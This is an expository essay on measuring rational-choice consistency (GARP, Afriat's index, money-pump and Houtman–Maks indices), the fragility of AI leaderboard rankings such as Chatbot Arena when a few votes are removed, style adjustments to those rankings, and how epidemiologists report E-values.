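| Week 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 apples and 8 bananas | $5 |
| Week 2 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 apples | $8 |

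In week 1, a shopper could have bought ten apples for $5, but she chose mixed fruit. In week 2, she could have bought the same mixed fruit for $8, but she spent $10 on the ten apples. If she always buys what she likes best and would rather have more fruit than less, she must prefer the mixed fruit to the apples and also the apples to the mixed fruit.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such cycles of any length. A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the person chose x when y cost no more, and revealed preferred to z if a chain of such choices leads from x to z. If x is revealed preferred to z, GARP requires that the person never chooses z when x is strictly cheaper. Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with every good explains all of them (Chen, Lanier and Quah 2024, *Goodness-of-fit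 and utility estimation*).

Passing the test can be very weak evidence of rationality. The shopper contradicts herself only if she spends at most a third of her money on apples in week 1 and at most a third on bananas in week 2. Someone who divided the $10 at random would do that one time in nine and look perfectly rational the other 89% of the time. More budgets make the test harder to pass by luck.

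### Three ways to score the contradiction

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index relaxes the test until the contradiction disappears. At efficiency level e, the analyst counts a rejected bundle as worse only if it cost no more than a share e of what the person spent. The index is the highest level at which the choices are consistent:

$$\text{CCEI} = \sup\{e \in [0,1] : \text{the choices satisfy GARP at efficiency } e\}$$

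The shopper's choice in week 1 shows a preference for the mixed fruit over the apples if e is at least 5/10, and her choice in week 2 shows the opposite preference if e is at least 8/10. The two choices are consistent for any e below 0.8, so her index is 0.8.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that satisfies GARP. Dropping either week removes the shopper's contradiction, so she scores 50%. The money pump index measures the share of her spending that a trader could extract from her. The trader buys ten apples for $5 at week 1's prices and sells them to her for the $10 she paid in week 2. The trader also buys the mixed fruit for $8 at week 2's prices and sells it to her for the $10 she paid in week 1. The profit is $7 on $20 of spending, or 35%.

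*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) lists several more measures, but *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls Afriat's index the most common measure of how close choices are to perfect rationality. It is common mainly because a computer can find it quickly by trying different values of e, whereas no known method for finding the Houtman–Maks index stays fast as the number of choices grows.

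In experiments, average scores on Afriat's index usually fall between about 0.85 and 0.98, depending on who takes part and how many budgets they face. The shopper's 0.8 is low by comparison, but two budgets are far too few to judge anyone by.

### What an efficiency of 0.8 means

Many papers would say that the shopper wastes 20% of her income. Echenique, who found at least 70 empirical papers that use the index, objects that waste requires a goal she could have reached for less money, and no utility function fits her choices. If her goal is just to get the same two bundles, she could have saved 35% instead of 20% by buying each bundle in the other week, for a total of $13.

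Polisson and Quah (2024) defend the index with a more careful definition in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Whichever bundle the shopper prefers, she overspent by at least 20% in at least one week. If she likes the mixed fruit at least as much as the apples, she could have done as well in week 2 for $8. If she prefers the apples, she could have done better in week 1 for $5. The smaller of the two savings is 20% of one week's budget, but only 10% of her total spending.

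Checking whether swapping bundles between weeks would save money is a poor test of irrationality, because choices can fail it and still satisfy GARP. Suppose someone buys one unit each of two foods in a week when both cost $1, and two units of each in a week when both cost $2. Swapping the bundles would cut the total from $10 to $8, but the choices satisfy GARP. The second week may have been a holiday, when a larger meal was worth the higher price.

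Echenique recommends the more careful wording, so the two sides disagree less about the definition than about how useful the index is. Echenique's objection to using the index to rank people is harder to answer. In one of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is clearly more consistent, yet both score 0.8, because a single bad pair of choices can determine the index. On the Houtman–Maks index, Alice scores 90% and Bob 50%. In another example, the person with the less stable tastes gets the higher efficiency score.

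### Revealed irrationality and breakdown points

All of these indices measure the least irrationality that could explain the data, whereas a breakdown point measures how much irrationality would overturn a particular conclusion. The difference matters because someone whose choices are perfectly consistent can still be mistaken. Someone who spends a whole budget on one vitamin at any price, in the false belief that it prevents colds, scores a perfect 1. So does an annotator who always votes for the longer answer. The choices of the employee who gives in to temptation under both pension defaults also don't contradict each other.

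The fruit example illustrates both the efficiency index and the breakdown point. Suppose the analyst has seen only week 1 and concludes that the shopper prefers the mixed fruit to ten apples. The efficiency index is 1, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with itself. The breakdown point is 50%. If she might have wasted half of the $10 she spent, she could have liked the mixed fruit no better than the ten apples, which cost $5, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

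Adding week 2 lowers the index to 0.8, so the analyst has to allow for overspending of at least 20%, but the breakdown point is still 50%. Suppose the analyst allows for 30% in either week. Week 2 then no longer shows that she prefers the apples, because the mixed fruit was only 20% cheaper, but week 1 still shows that she prefers the mixed fruit. The conclusion therefore holds for any allowance between 20% and 50%, even though her choices are inconsistent.

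An inferred preference can also be fragile when the index is 1. If a shopper spends $10 on one bundle when another costs $9.90, overspending by 1% is enough to undo the inference that they prefer the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the Houtman–Maks index and two related measures under the heading of a "robustness margin" for inverse reinforcement learning. All three measure how close the data are to rational choice, not how much irrationality would overturn an inferred preference.

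### Welfare bounds that widen with the allowed error

Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, bring the two ideas together. They assume that a bundle b is worth u(b) dollars to the buyer and that money left over is worth its face value. This is quasilinear utility, and it implies that a change in income doesn't affect how much of these goods a person wants. They then let each choice fall short of the best available one by up to ε dollars:

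$$\max_{b}\,\big[u(b) - c_t(b)\big] \;-\; \big[u(b_t) - c_t(b_t)\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

where cₜ(b) is the cost of bundle b at the prices in period t, and bₜ is the bundle the person bought then. Let D be how many dollars more the mixed fruit is worth to the shopper than the ten apples. In week 1 she paid $5 more for the mixed fruit, so D is at least 5 − ε. In week 2 she turned down the mixed fruit although it was $2 cheaper, so D is at most ε − 2.

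| Allowed error per week (ε) | How much more the mixed fruit is worth |
|---|---|
| Below $3.50 | No value fits |
| $3.50 | $1.50 |
| $4.00 | $1.00 to $2.00 |
| $5.00 | $0.00 to $3.00 |
| $6.00 | −$1.00 to $4.00 |

The smallest error that fits the data, which Allen and Rehbeck call ε\*, is $3.50. This is half of the trader's $7 profit, because ε\* equals the largest average profit per trade from any money pump. The breakdown point is $5, the error at which the lower limit on D reaches zero. An analyst who assumed exact rationality would get no answer, because the lower limit on D would be above the upper limit.

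Allen and Rehbeck suggest a similar calculation for predictions, which finds the largest error at which the data still imply that a predicted quantity is below a chosen level. They relate this to the breakdown frontiers of Masten and Poirier. Suppose a household buys 1,000 gallons of gasoline a year and the price rises by 10 cents. With an error of ε dollars a year, its purchases can rise by at most 2ε/0.10 gallons, so the conclusion that it will buy no more than 1,050 gallons holds for ε up to $2.50. If the price rises by 50 cents, the same conclusion holds for ε up to $12.50, because buying more after a larger price increase is a more expensive mistake.

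Allen and Rehbeck apply their method to gasoline data from the 2001 U.S. National Household Travel Survey. Annual consumption is estimated from odometer readings and fuel efficiency, and prices are county averages. Because the survey covers each household only once, they smooth the data to estimate what a representative household with average income would buy at each price. The estimated demand sometimes rises with the price, which cannot happen under exact quasilinear utility. They describe the minimum error needed to fit the estimated demand as small and the plotted welfare bounds as "surprisingly narrow" at every level of smoothing they tried. The bounds on quantities depended noticeably on the smoothing.

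The application is less reassuring about sensitivity than it sounds, because Allen and Rehbeck focus on bounds with ε set to its minimum. This assumes that people's mistakes are no larger than their contradictions reveal, yet the vitamin buyer's ε\* is zero however large the mistake. They defend the choice as a natural extension of standard practice, which sets ε to zero, and acknowledge that the error could be larger in a setting very different from the data. To get a breakdown point, the analyst would have to raise ε until the sign of a welfare change became uncertain.

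Smoothing also combines many people, which can hide their errors. If one household buys 2 units at $1 and 6 at $2, its minimum error is $2 per period. If another buys 6 and then 2, their average is 4 units at both prices, which shows no error. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, prove that the minimum error for average purchases never exceeds the average of the individual minimum errors. In supermarket data covering 375 goods and 26 periods, every household violated quasilinear utility, but average purchases were consistent with it. Averaging helps predict total demand if the errors are unrelated. It doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and ε\* doesn't detect that mistake either if it is consistent.

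### When no utility function fits best

A natural alternative to bounds is to find the utility function that best fits the choices and read the person's preferences from it. Chen and colleagues show that a best-fitting function may not exist. Suppose a shopper with $12 buys 4 apples and 4 bananas when apples cost $2 and bananas $1. Later, when apples cost $1 and bananas $2, she buys 2 apples and 5 bananas. The second bundle would have cost $9 on the first trip, so she must prefer the first bundle. But the first bundle would have cost exactly $12 on the second trip, so she should have bought it again.

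Since she strictly prefers the first bundle, a slightly smaller and cheaper version of it would still have been at least as good as what she bought. The saving may be tiny if she values the two bundles almost equally, but it can't be zero. For any utility function that nearly fits, another fits better, so no utility function fits best. Chen and colleagues find the same problem with several standard measures of fit.

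The Houtman–Maks index is an exception, because it only counts the choices that don't fit, but it can jump when the data change slightly. If the shopper had bought 3.99 apples and 4.02 bananas on the first trip, that bundle would have cost $12.03 on the second, and the contradiction would vanish, raising her score from 50% to 100%. Afriat's index doesn't jump, but it gives her a perfect 1 with or without the contradiction. Chen and colleagues prove that no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to choices that satisfy GARP.

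They propose replacing the best fit with a criterion for when one bundle is robustly preferred to another. The analyst looks for a benchmark utility function such that every function that fits at least as well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. In the original fruit example, with fit measured by Afriat's index, the mixed fruit is robustly preferred to the apples. Every function that implies overspending of less than 50% ranks it above the apples, so any benchmark that implies overspending between 20% and 50% works. The criterion requires only that at least one benchmark work, but the worst-fitting one that does would give the breakdown point.

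The result depends on how the analyst measures fit. A utility function that favours the mixed fruit explains the choice in week 1 but not the one in week 2, and a function that favours the apples does the reverse. Each misses one choice, so neither bundle is robustly preferred under the Houtman–Maks index. Afriat's index breaks the tie by assuming that a 20% mistake is more plausible than a 50% one. This assumption about people seems reasonable for fruit, but the analyst can't confirm it from the purchases.

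Chen and colleagues applied the criterion to American households' supermarket purchases and estimated how much more of other drinks would compensate the households for a 25% cut in soda. The Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks indices gave broadly similar bounds, though those from Varian's index, which allows a different efficiency for each purchase, were consistently the narrowest. The similarity suggests that the choice of index matters less in these data than in the fruit example, although none of the three would detect a habit of buying too much soda at every price.

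### How often people err and what it costs

The Houtman–Maks index counts mistakes, which reveals little about the harm they do. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) shows that the welfare effect of a policy depends on people's preferences multiplied by the probability of each choice given those preferences. For example, the average loss is 30 cents if 30% of people choose a product worth $1 less to them than the alternative, but $20 if 2% choose one worth $1,000 less.

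Their summary of an earlier result by Manski shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose a planner knows that treatment A would help exactly 60% of patients and treatment B would help exactly 50%. Giving everyone A helps 60%. If patients choose for themselves, the share who benefit could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It is 100% if every patient responds to at least one treatment and picks one that works. It is 10% if only 10% respond to both treatments and everyone else picks the wrong one. To decide whether to let patients choose, the planner needs to know how patients' mistakes relate to their needs.

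Choice data alone rarely provide that information. Manski and Sheshinski argue that behavioural economists have been too confident in recommending policies for people who make mistakes, because different combinations of preferences and errors can produce the same choices. They also find that making people more rational doesn't always mean a planner should offer them more options. They assume that everyone has stable underlying preferences, so their analysis leaves out cases in which annotators have no settled view.

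A breakdown point for a claim about average welfare therefore needs a limit on the number of mistakes and a limit on the welfare lost from each one, such as Allen and Rehbeck's ε.

### Testing AI models for consistency

Researchers have begun to apply the same tests to language models. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes giving a model a role and a budget, asking it to divide the money among goods at many different prices, and calculating Afriat's index from the answers. Developers could use the index's shortfall from 1 as a training penalty without needing human labels, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other. Drawing the prices at random avoids exact ties like the one in the $12 example, so an index of 1 almost certainly means the choices satisfy GARP.

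In a 2023 experiment that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, averaged above 0.997 on tasks about risk, time, sharing with others and food, higher than people in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews suggests that richer tests might expose more violations, and they are easy to run because a model can answer thousands of questions. Another study that Andrews cites found that giving a model a persona such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced its compliance with GARP, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

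Consistency can be useful in its own right. *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses revealed preference theory to improve foundation models, and Andrews reports that training one on artificial choices that satisfy GARP made it substantially better at predicting what consumers buy. But Andrews stresses that a coherent model can still have terrible goals. For example, a model that always spent its whole budget on the most harmful item would get a perfect consistency score of 1.

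GARP tests also check weaker assumptions than the ones developers usually make when they train on preference votes. According to the survey, the Bradley–Terry model is strictly more demanding than GARP because it requires both a consistent ranking and a particular formula for how often one answer beats another. A model or an annotator could therefore pass every GARP test and still violate the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to turn votes into rewards.

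## Removing votes from AI preference leaderboards

Public leaderboards also use the Bradley–Terry model, but to rank chatbots rather than train them. Chatbot Arena, for example, converts its visitors' votes into scores that rank the chatbots. Researchers have tested these rankings by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the order. The size of that set is a breakdown point, measured in votes that perhaps should not have counted. This appears to be the only such stress test on large sets of human votes about deployed AI systems.

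### A test from economics

The test comes from econometrics. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) points out that a study's sample never quite matches the people a policy will affect. Surveyors can't find some households, others refuse to answer, and conditions change between the study and the policy. If a conclusion depends on a few observations, it may not hold in even a slightly different population.

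An analyst can't check every subset. There are over a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, so checking them all at one second each would take more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing each observation separately, add up the largest effects, and rerun the analysis once without those observations.

In a trial of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households, access to credit appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks. Removing one household turned this into a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 turned it into a statistically significant gain of $7.03. The original estimate had a standard error of $5.88, so its sign was uncertain anyway. But some precise results were fragile too. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample could change the sign of certain effects on health. Removing 5% or even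 10% of the data did not overturn other results. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) later applied the method to gene activity.

### How the test works on votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the test to leaderboards. To find out whether the leading model would keep first place, they:

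1. fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and record the gap between the top two scores;
2. estimate how much the gap would shrink without each vote;
3. remove the votes with the largest effects, up to a chosen number;
4. refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

The test for the top five repeats this for pairs with one model inside the top five and one outside, starting with the closest pair. With about 50,000 votes, the check takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

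The estimate in step 2 is a standard approximation for logistic regression. Removing vote n changes the fitted scores by about

$$\Delta\hat\theta \approx -(y_n - p_n)\,H^{-1}x_n$$

Here yₙ is 1 if the first model in the pair won and 0 if it lost, pₙ is the fitted probability that it wins, and xₙ records which two models were compared. The matrix H measures how much information the votes contain about the scores. Upsets have large effects because yₙ is far from pₙ. Votes on models with few comparisons also have large effects.

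If only two models compete and A has a votes, removing one of A's votes shrinks the gap by about 1/a. When A leads by 51 votes to 49, the gap is 0.040, and the approximation correctly predicts that removing two of A's votes will produce a tie. When A leads by 70 to 30, it predicts that a tie requires removing 59 votes, but 40 are enough. The approximation is accurate only for small removals, so the refit is essential.

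If the ranking changes when the model is refit without the selected votes, that change is certain. But the search can miss votes that have little effect one at a time and a large effect together, so failing to find a small set doesn't prove that a ranking is stable. Even when the search finds a set that changes the ranking, a smaller one may exist.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked model in a Chatbot Arena dataset by removing two of the 57,477 votes. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In each removed vote, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model's answer to the runner-up's. One visitor had asked how to package Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. Without these two losses, the runner-up moves into first place. Huang and colleagues also asked a later model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and it rated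 the runner-up's as clearly better both times.

That doesn't show that mistaken votes are common. Upsets have the most influence, so the search will tend to pick votes that look like mistakes from any dataset that contains a few. The fit also doesn't use the content of the prompts and answers, so removing other upsets might have had the same effect.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) ran similar searches on seven datasets. It also tested reversing votes, adding votes and removing whole models. The table combines the two studies and gives the number of changes that replaced the leader. MT-bench is a set of curated questions for chatbots. The sports results are there for comparison.

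| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 179 | 12 |
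| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | not tested | not tested |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | not tested | not tested |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 | 46 |

Altering less than 1% of the comparisons changed the leader on every crowdsourced leaderboard. As with the developer's 70%, reversing comparisons was more effective than removing them, and usually took little more than half as many changes. WebDev Arena is the exception. Both studies count a tie as half a win for each model, so the difference between 18 and 179 removals probably comes from how they searched for comparisons to remove. Huang and colleagues confirmed by refitting that 18 removals were enough, which suggests that 179 is far from the minimum.

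Adding votes changed the leader less often than removing them did. Nine extra votes were enough to change it on Chatbot Arena, even if each went to the higher-ranked model in its pair, because a win over a weaker model still raises the runner-up's score. On human-judged MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, the search found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5% more votes.

The Chatbot Arena ranking as a whole was much more stable than its top place. After Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 influential votes, the rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ) was still about 0.985. With 64 models, that means only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs had changed order.

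Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. Removing the most influential one, with 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 others by up to ten places. In theory, the Bradley–Terry order of two models doesn't depend on which others take part, so these changes must come from sampling noise, a poor fit or both. On MT-bench, removing a model with 30.3% of the comparisons left the order of the others unchanged.

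### Why near ties have tiny thresholds

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it used expert-level annotators and questions designed to distinguish between models. It had 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, who judged answers to 80 questions. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask whatever they like, and strong models may answer many of their prompts equally well.

Better annotation may help, but the gap between the models seems to matter more. MT-bench compares only six models, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues could swap second and third place by removing 13 votes from the same experts. On Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues found that leaving out the runner-up raised the threshold from 2 votes to 38, and leaving out the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63. The clearest evidence comes from NBA games, whose results don't depend on an annotator's judgement.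 Removing 17 of 109,892 games still changes the top team, probably because the best teams are about equally good.

Suppose that 10 million people compare models A and B, all reading both answers carefully, and A wins by 50.1% to 49.9%. A's share is more than six standard errors above one half, so sampling error is a very unlikely explanation. But removing 20,000 of A's votes, 0.2% of the total, produces a tie. This fraction is small because the preference is small, not because anything is wrong with the data, and it would still be 0.2% with a billion votes split the same way.

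Broderick and colleagues reach the same conclusion for statistical estimates in general. Fragility depends on the size of an effect relative to the noise in the data. It doesn't disappear in large samples, and it can occur even when the model is correct and there are no outliers. They advise researchers to keep fragile results but to be more careful about applying them to other populations.

Near ties are common on leaderboards. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 4 May only 50 points separated first place from 50th on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. On the site's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the first model would beat the 50th about 57% of the time (the paper gives 53%). Neighbouring models are about one point apart on average, so a model would beat the one ranked just below it 50.14% of the time. If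 only votes from their direct contests counted, removing about 0.3% of them would produce a tie.

Reversing the order of two models matters little if they were already indistinguishable. Arena also publishes ranks that allow for sampling error, so models can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes, rather than 2, to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test that required the lower model to finish significantly above the higher one, which took 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19. Those 19 votes are still only 0.03% of the total, so allowing for sampling error doesn't make the ranking robust.

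A near tie can also hide strong disagreement. If half of the voters prefer A by 70 to 30 and the other half prefer B by the same margin, one vote can decide the overall order, even though each group has a clear preference. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and found that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancelled each other out. Voters using the same language agreed much more. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 models in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages.

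### What the threshold implies about voters

If the search has found the true minimum, removing any 91 of the human votes would not change which model is first on MT-bench. First place would therefore be safe even if those votes came from people who clicked at random or didn't belong in the sample, provided that the right correction is to discard them. If the votes should have gone to the other model, the relevant threshold is 46 reversals.

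This worst case requires the bad votes to be the most influential ones, which is unlikely to result from ordinary carelessness. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. The leader kept first place every time on all datasets except Chatbot Arena with human votes, where it kept first place 77 times even though each removal took out about 575 votes. The worst case is more realistic when someone manipulates the votes deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings.

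The threshold doesn't account for a mild bias that all voters share. Suppose a taste for longer or more confident answers raises every voter's probability of choosing A over B from 45% to 55%. To undo A's lead, an analyst would have to remove 10% of the votes, a larger share than for any dataset in the table. A's lead would look very stable, even though B would get most of the votes without the bias. Because the bias slightly affects every voter, there is no small group of bad votes to find.

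### Adjusting scores for style

Leaderboards partly deal with shared bias by adding measured features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena did this for length and for Markdown formatting, meaning headers, lists and bold text. With one feature, the model becomes

$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z$$

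where θ is a model's score, z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the effect of style on votes. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, which LMSYS then normalised. Fitting θ and γ together gives scores that compare models as if their answers had the same style.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. One unit of normalised length would therefore turn an even contest into 56 to 44. That is worth about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, almost as much as the 50 points between first and 50th place in May 2026. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Rankings also depended on which features were adjusted for, with Claude 3 Opus coming 14th when only length was adjusted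 for and 8th when only formatting was.

The platforms have since adjusted for other features. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, though the fitted effects of tone were much smaller than that of length. With the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found two more biases in 2026, in votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the chat had an advantage, so the site now adjusts for both. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

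Screen position and loading time are easier cases than length, because neither is part of the answer. LMSYS warns that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case adjusting for length removes credit the model deserves. LMSYS also describes its analysis as observational and plans randomised trials, though the trials would not show whether voters are right to care about length.

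None of these adjustments measures how confident an answer sounds. If voters reward unjustified confidence, the adjusted scores will still favour models that sound confident, and removing a few votes won't reveal the problem.

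## How sensitivity numbers are read, calibrated and used in published research

A developer who knows that a bias that shifts the odds by a factor of 2.33 would overturn a 70% vote still has to judge whether a bias that large is plausible. Epidemiologists have had to make the same judgement about the E-value since 2017, and several reviews have examined how they do so. Use of the E-value spread quickly, but many authors reported it without comparing it with anything.

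### What researchers concluded from 516 E-values

In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), Blum, Tan and Ioannidis searched for every paper published by the end of 2018 that cited either of the two founding papers and gave E-values for its own data. They found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened at least some of their main results, and seven of those named a possible confounder.

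E-values were not clearly lower where authors thought confounding was a problem, although one would expect them to be. The last column below gives the risk ratio behind each median E-value, calculated by reversing the E-value formula.

| Authors' view of confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value | Corresponding risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 | 1.28 |
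| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 | 1.25 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 | 1.34 |

This doesn't prove the authors wrong, because an E-value of 1.8 can be reassuring for one outcome and worrying for another. But only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field. The medians are taken over individual E-values, about six per paper, so a few papers with long tables may strongly affect them.

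VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, point to a more encouraging figure from the same review. The median E-value for the confidence limit nearest to no effect was 1.49 in papers whose authors thought confounding was unlikely to matter and 1.28 in papers whose authors thought it was likely to. Nobody tested whether that difference could be due to chance, and 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate.

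Blum and colleagues also matched 69 of the papers with others from the same journal issue that had no E-values. The two groups reported effects of similar size. Of the 69 comparison papers, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding. Of the 69 papers with E-values, 44 concluded that it was unlikely to affect their findings. Blum and colleagues worry that easy calculation "may compound the already poor handling of confounding". VanderWeele and Mathur are more troubled by the 52 papers that ignored the problem.

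The comparison can't show whether calculating an E-value makes authors overconfident, since authors who expect a reassuring number may be more likely to calculate one. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect this happens often. The E-values for confidence intervals in the review were somewhat larger than those in another study, which had calculated them for whole fields whether or not the original authors had done so. VanderWeele and Mathur want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis, so that authors can't leave it out when the result is unfavorable.

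### Uptake and software

The paper that named the E-value had 1,431 citations by September 2021, according to *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022). Citations overstate use, though. Gaster, Eggertsen and colleagues (2023) wrote a tutorial, *Quantifying the impact of unmeasured confounding in observational studies*, partly because use was "not widespread", and Andrade (2026), in *The E-Value in Regression*, is still surprised that so few psychiatric studies report one.

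The best recent figures come from *Use of Sensitivity Analyses to Assess Uncontrolled Confounding from Unmeasured Variables* (Latour, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 158 studies comparing the safety or effectiveness of one drug with another, published between 2017 and mid-2022. Uncontrolled confounding came up as a possible concern in 93% of them, but only 53% included an analysis of how much an unmeasured variable might matter. The most common such analysis was the E-value in medical journals (21% of articles) and repeating the analysis on a restricted group of patients in epidemiology journals (22%).

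Sensitivity analysis is less common in other kinds of study. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* (2025) reviewed trials that compare patients on a new treatment with people outside the trial, where confounding is an obvious danger. Only 17.8% included any sensitivity analysis of the main outcome, and 1.1% (two trials) included a quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how far a systematic error could move the result. In eight trials the sensitivity analysis disagreed with the main one, and only two of the eight trial reports discussed why. Studies that do include a bias analysis often leave out the reasoning behind it. *Current Trends in Quantitative Bias Analysis for Unmeasured Confounders* (2023) found 26 studies that had applied such methods, and 14 did not report how they had identified the confounders.

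Researchers already have many methods to choose from. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative bias analysis methods for summary level epidemiologic data*, counted 57 that need only a study's published results, 29 of them for unmeasured confounding. Most of the 57 correct the estimate for an assumed bias, and 18 calculate how much bias would explain the finding away. But only 22 of the 53 articles describing them came with code or an online tool. The E-value has an R package and several web calculators, and Andrade calls the calculation "ridiculously simple". The robustness value has free software too. Convenience probably explains much of the E-value's lead, since the more informative methods require the analyst to supply numbers about the confounder.

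The E-value has also spread to other fields. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adapts it to regressions with continuous variables. In *Navigating Unmeasured Confounding in Nonexperimental Psychological Research*, Bi, Merrin, Li and colleagues introduce it to psychologists and argue that the usual warning about correlation and causation at the end of a paper has not done enough to advance the science. The Association for Psychological Science included this tutorial in its *Nine Practical Guides to Support Your Research in 2026*.

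*Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, the analysis plan for a large repeated survey of wellbeing, goes furthest by giving every reported association an E-value. This prevents selective reporting, but a reader who faces hundreds of E-values is unlikely to think hard about the confounders behind each one.

### One number, opposite readings

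Two medical papers from 2026 show how much interpretations of E-values can vary. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* links unnecessary use of acid-reducing drugs to worse outcomes, with an E-value of 2.12 for the estimate and 1.16 for the confidence interval. It presents these figures, along with larger ones for another group of patients, as support that the findings are robust. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* also reports an E-value of about 1.16 for its confidence interval, but calls this robustness "only modest" and adds that an E-value is not evidence of causality.

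Some authors judge E-values against fixed cut-offs. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* calls E-values "expected values", treats anything above 9 as high, and gives 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal effect. *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, on cannabis and facial birth defects, reports that 71.4% of its minimum E-values exceeded 5, cites this as a reason to dismiss uncontrolled confounding, and concludes that its results meet the criteria for causal inference. VanderWeele and Mathur say they have never proposed cut-offs, because the same E-value means different things for different exposures and outcomes.

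Cut-offs are especially misleading when the exposure is continuous, because the analyst chooses how large a change to consider. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that death rates are 1.089 times as high at 9 micrograms of air pollution per cubic metre as at 5, which gives an E-value of 1.40. If each microgram raised the death rate by the same proportion, the E-value would be 1.17 for a difference of one microgram and 1.66 for a difference of eight. VanderWeele and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that people with very different exposures probably differ more in other ways too, so a larger E-value is needed. Similarly, a taste for length affects the developer's votes more when A is three times as long as B than when it is 10% longer, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the difference in length.

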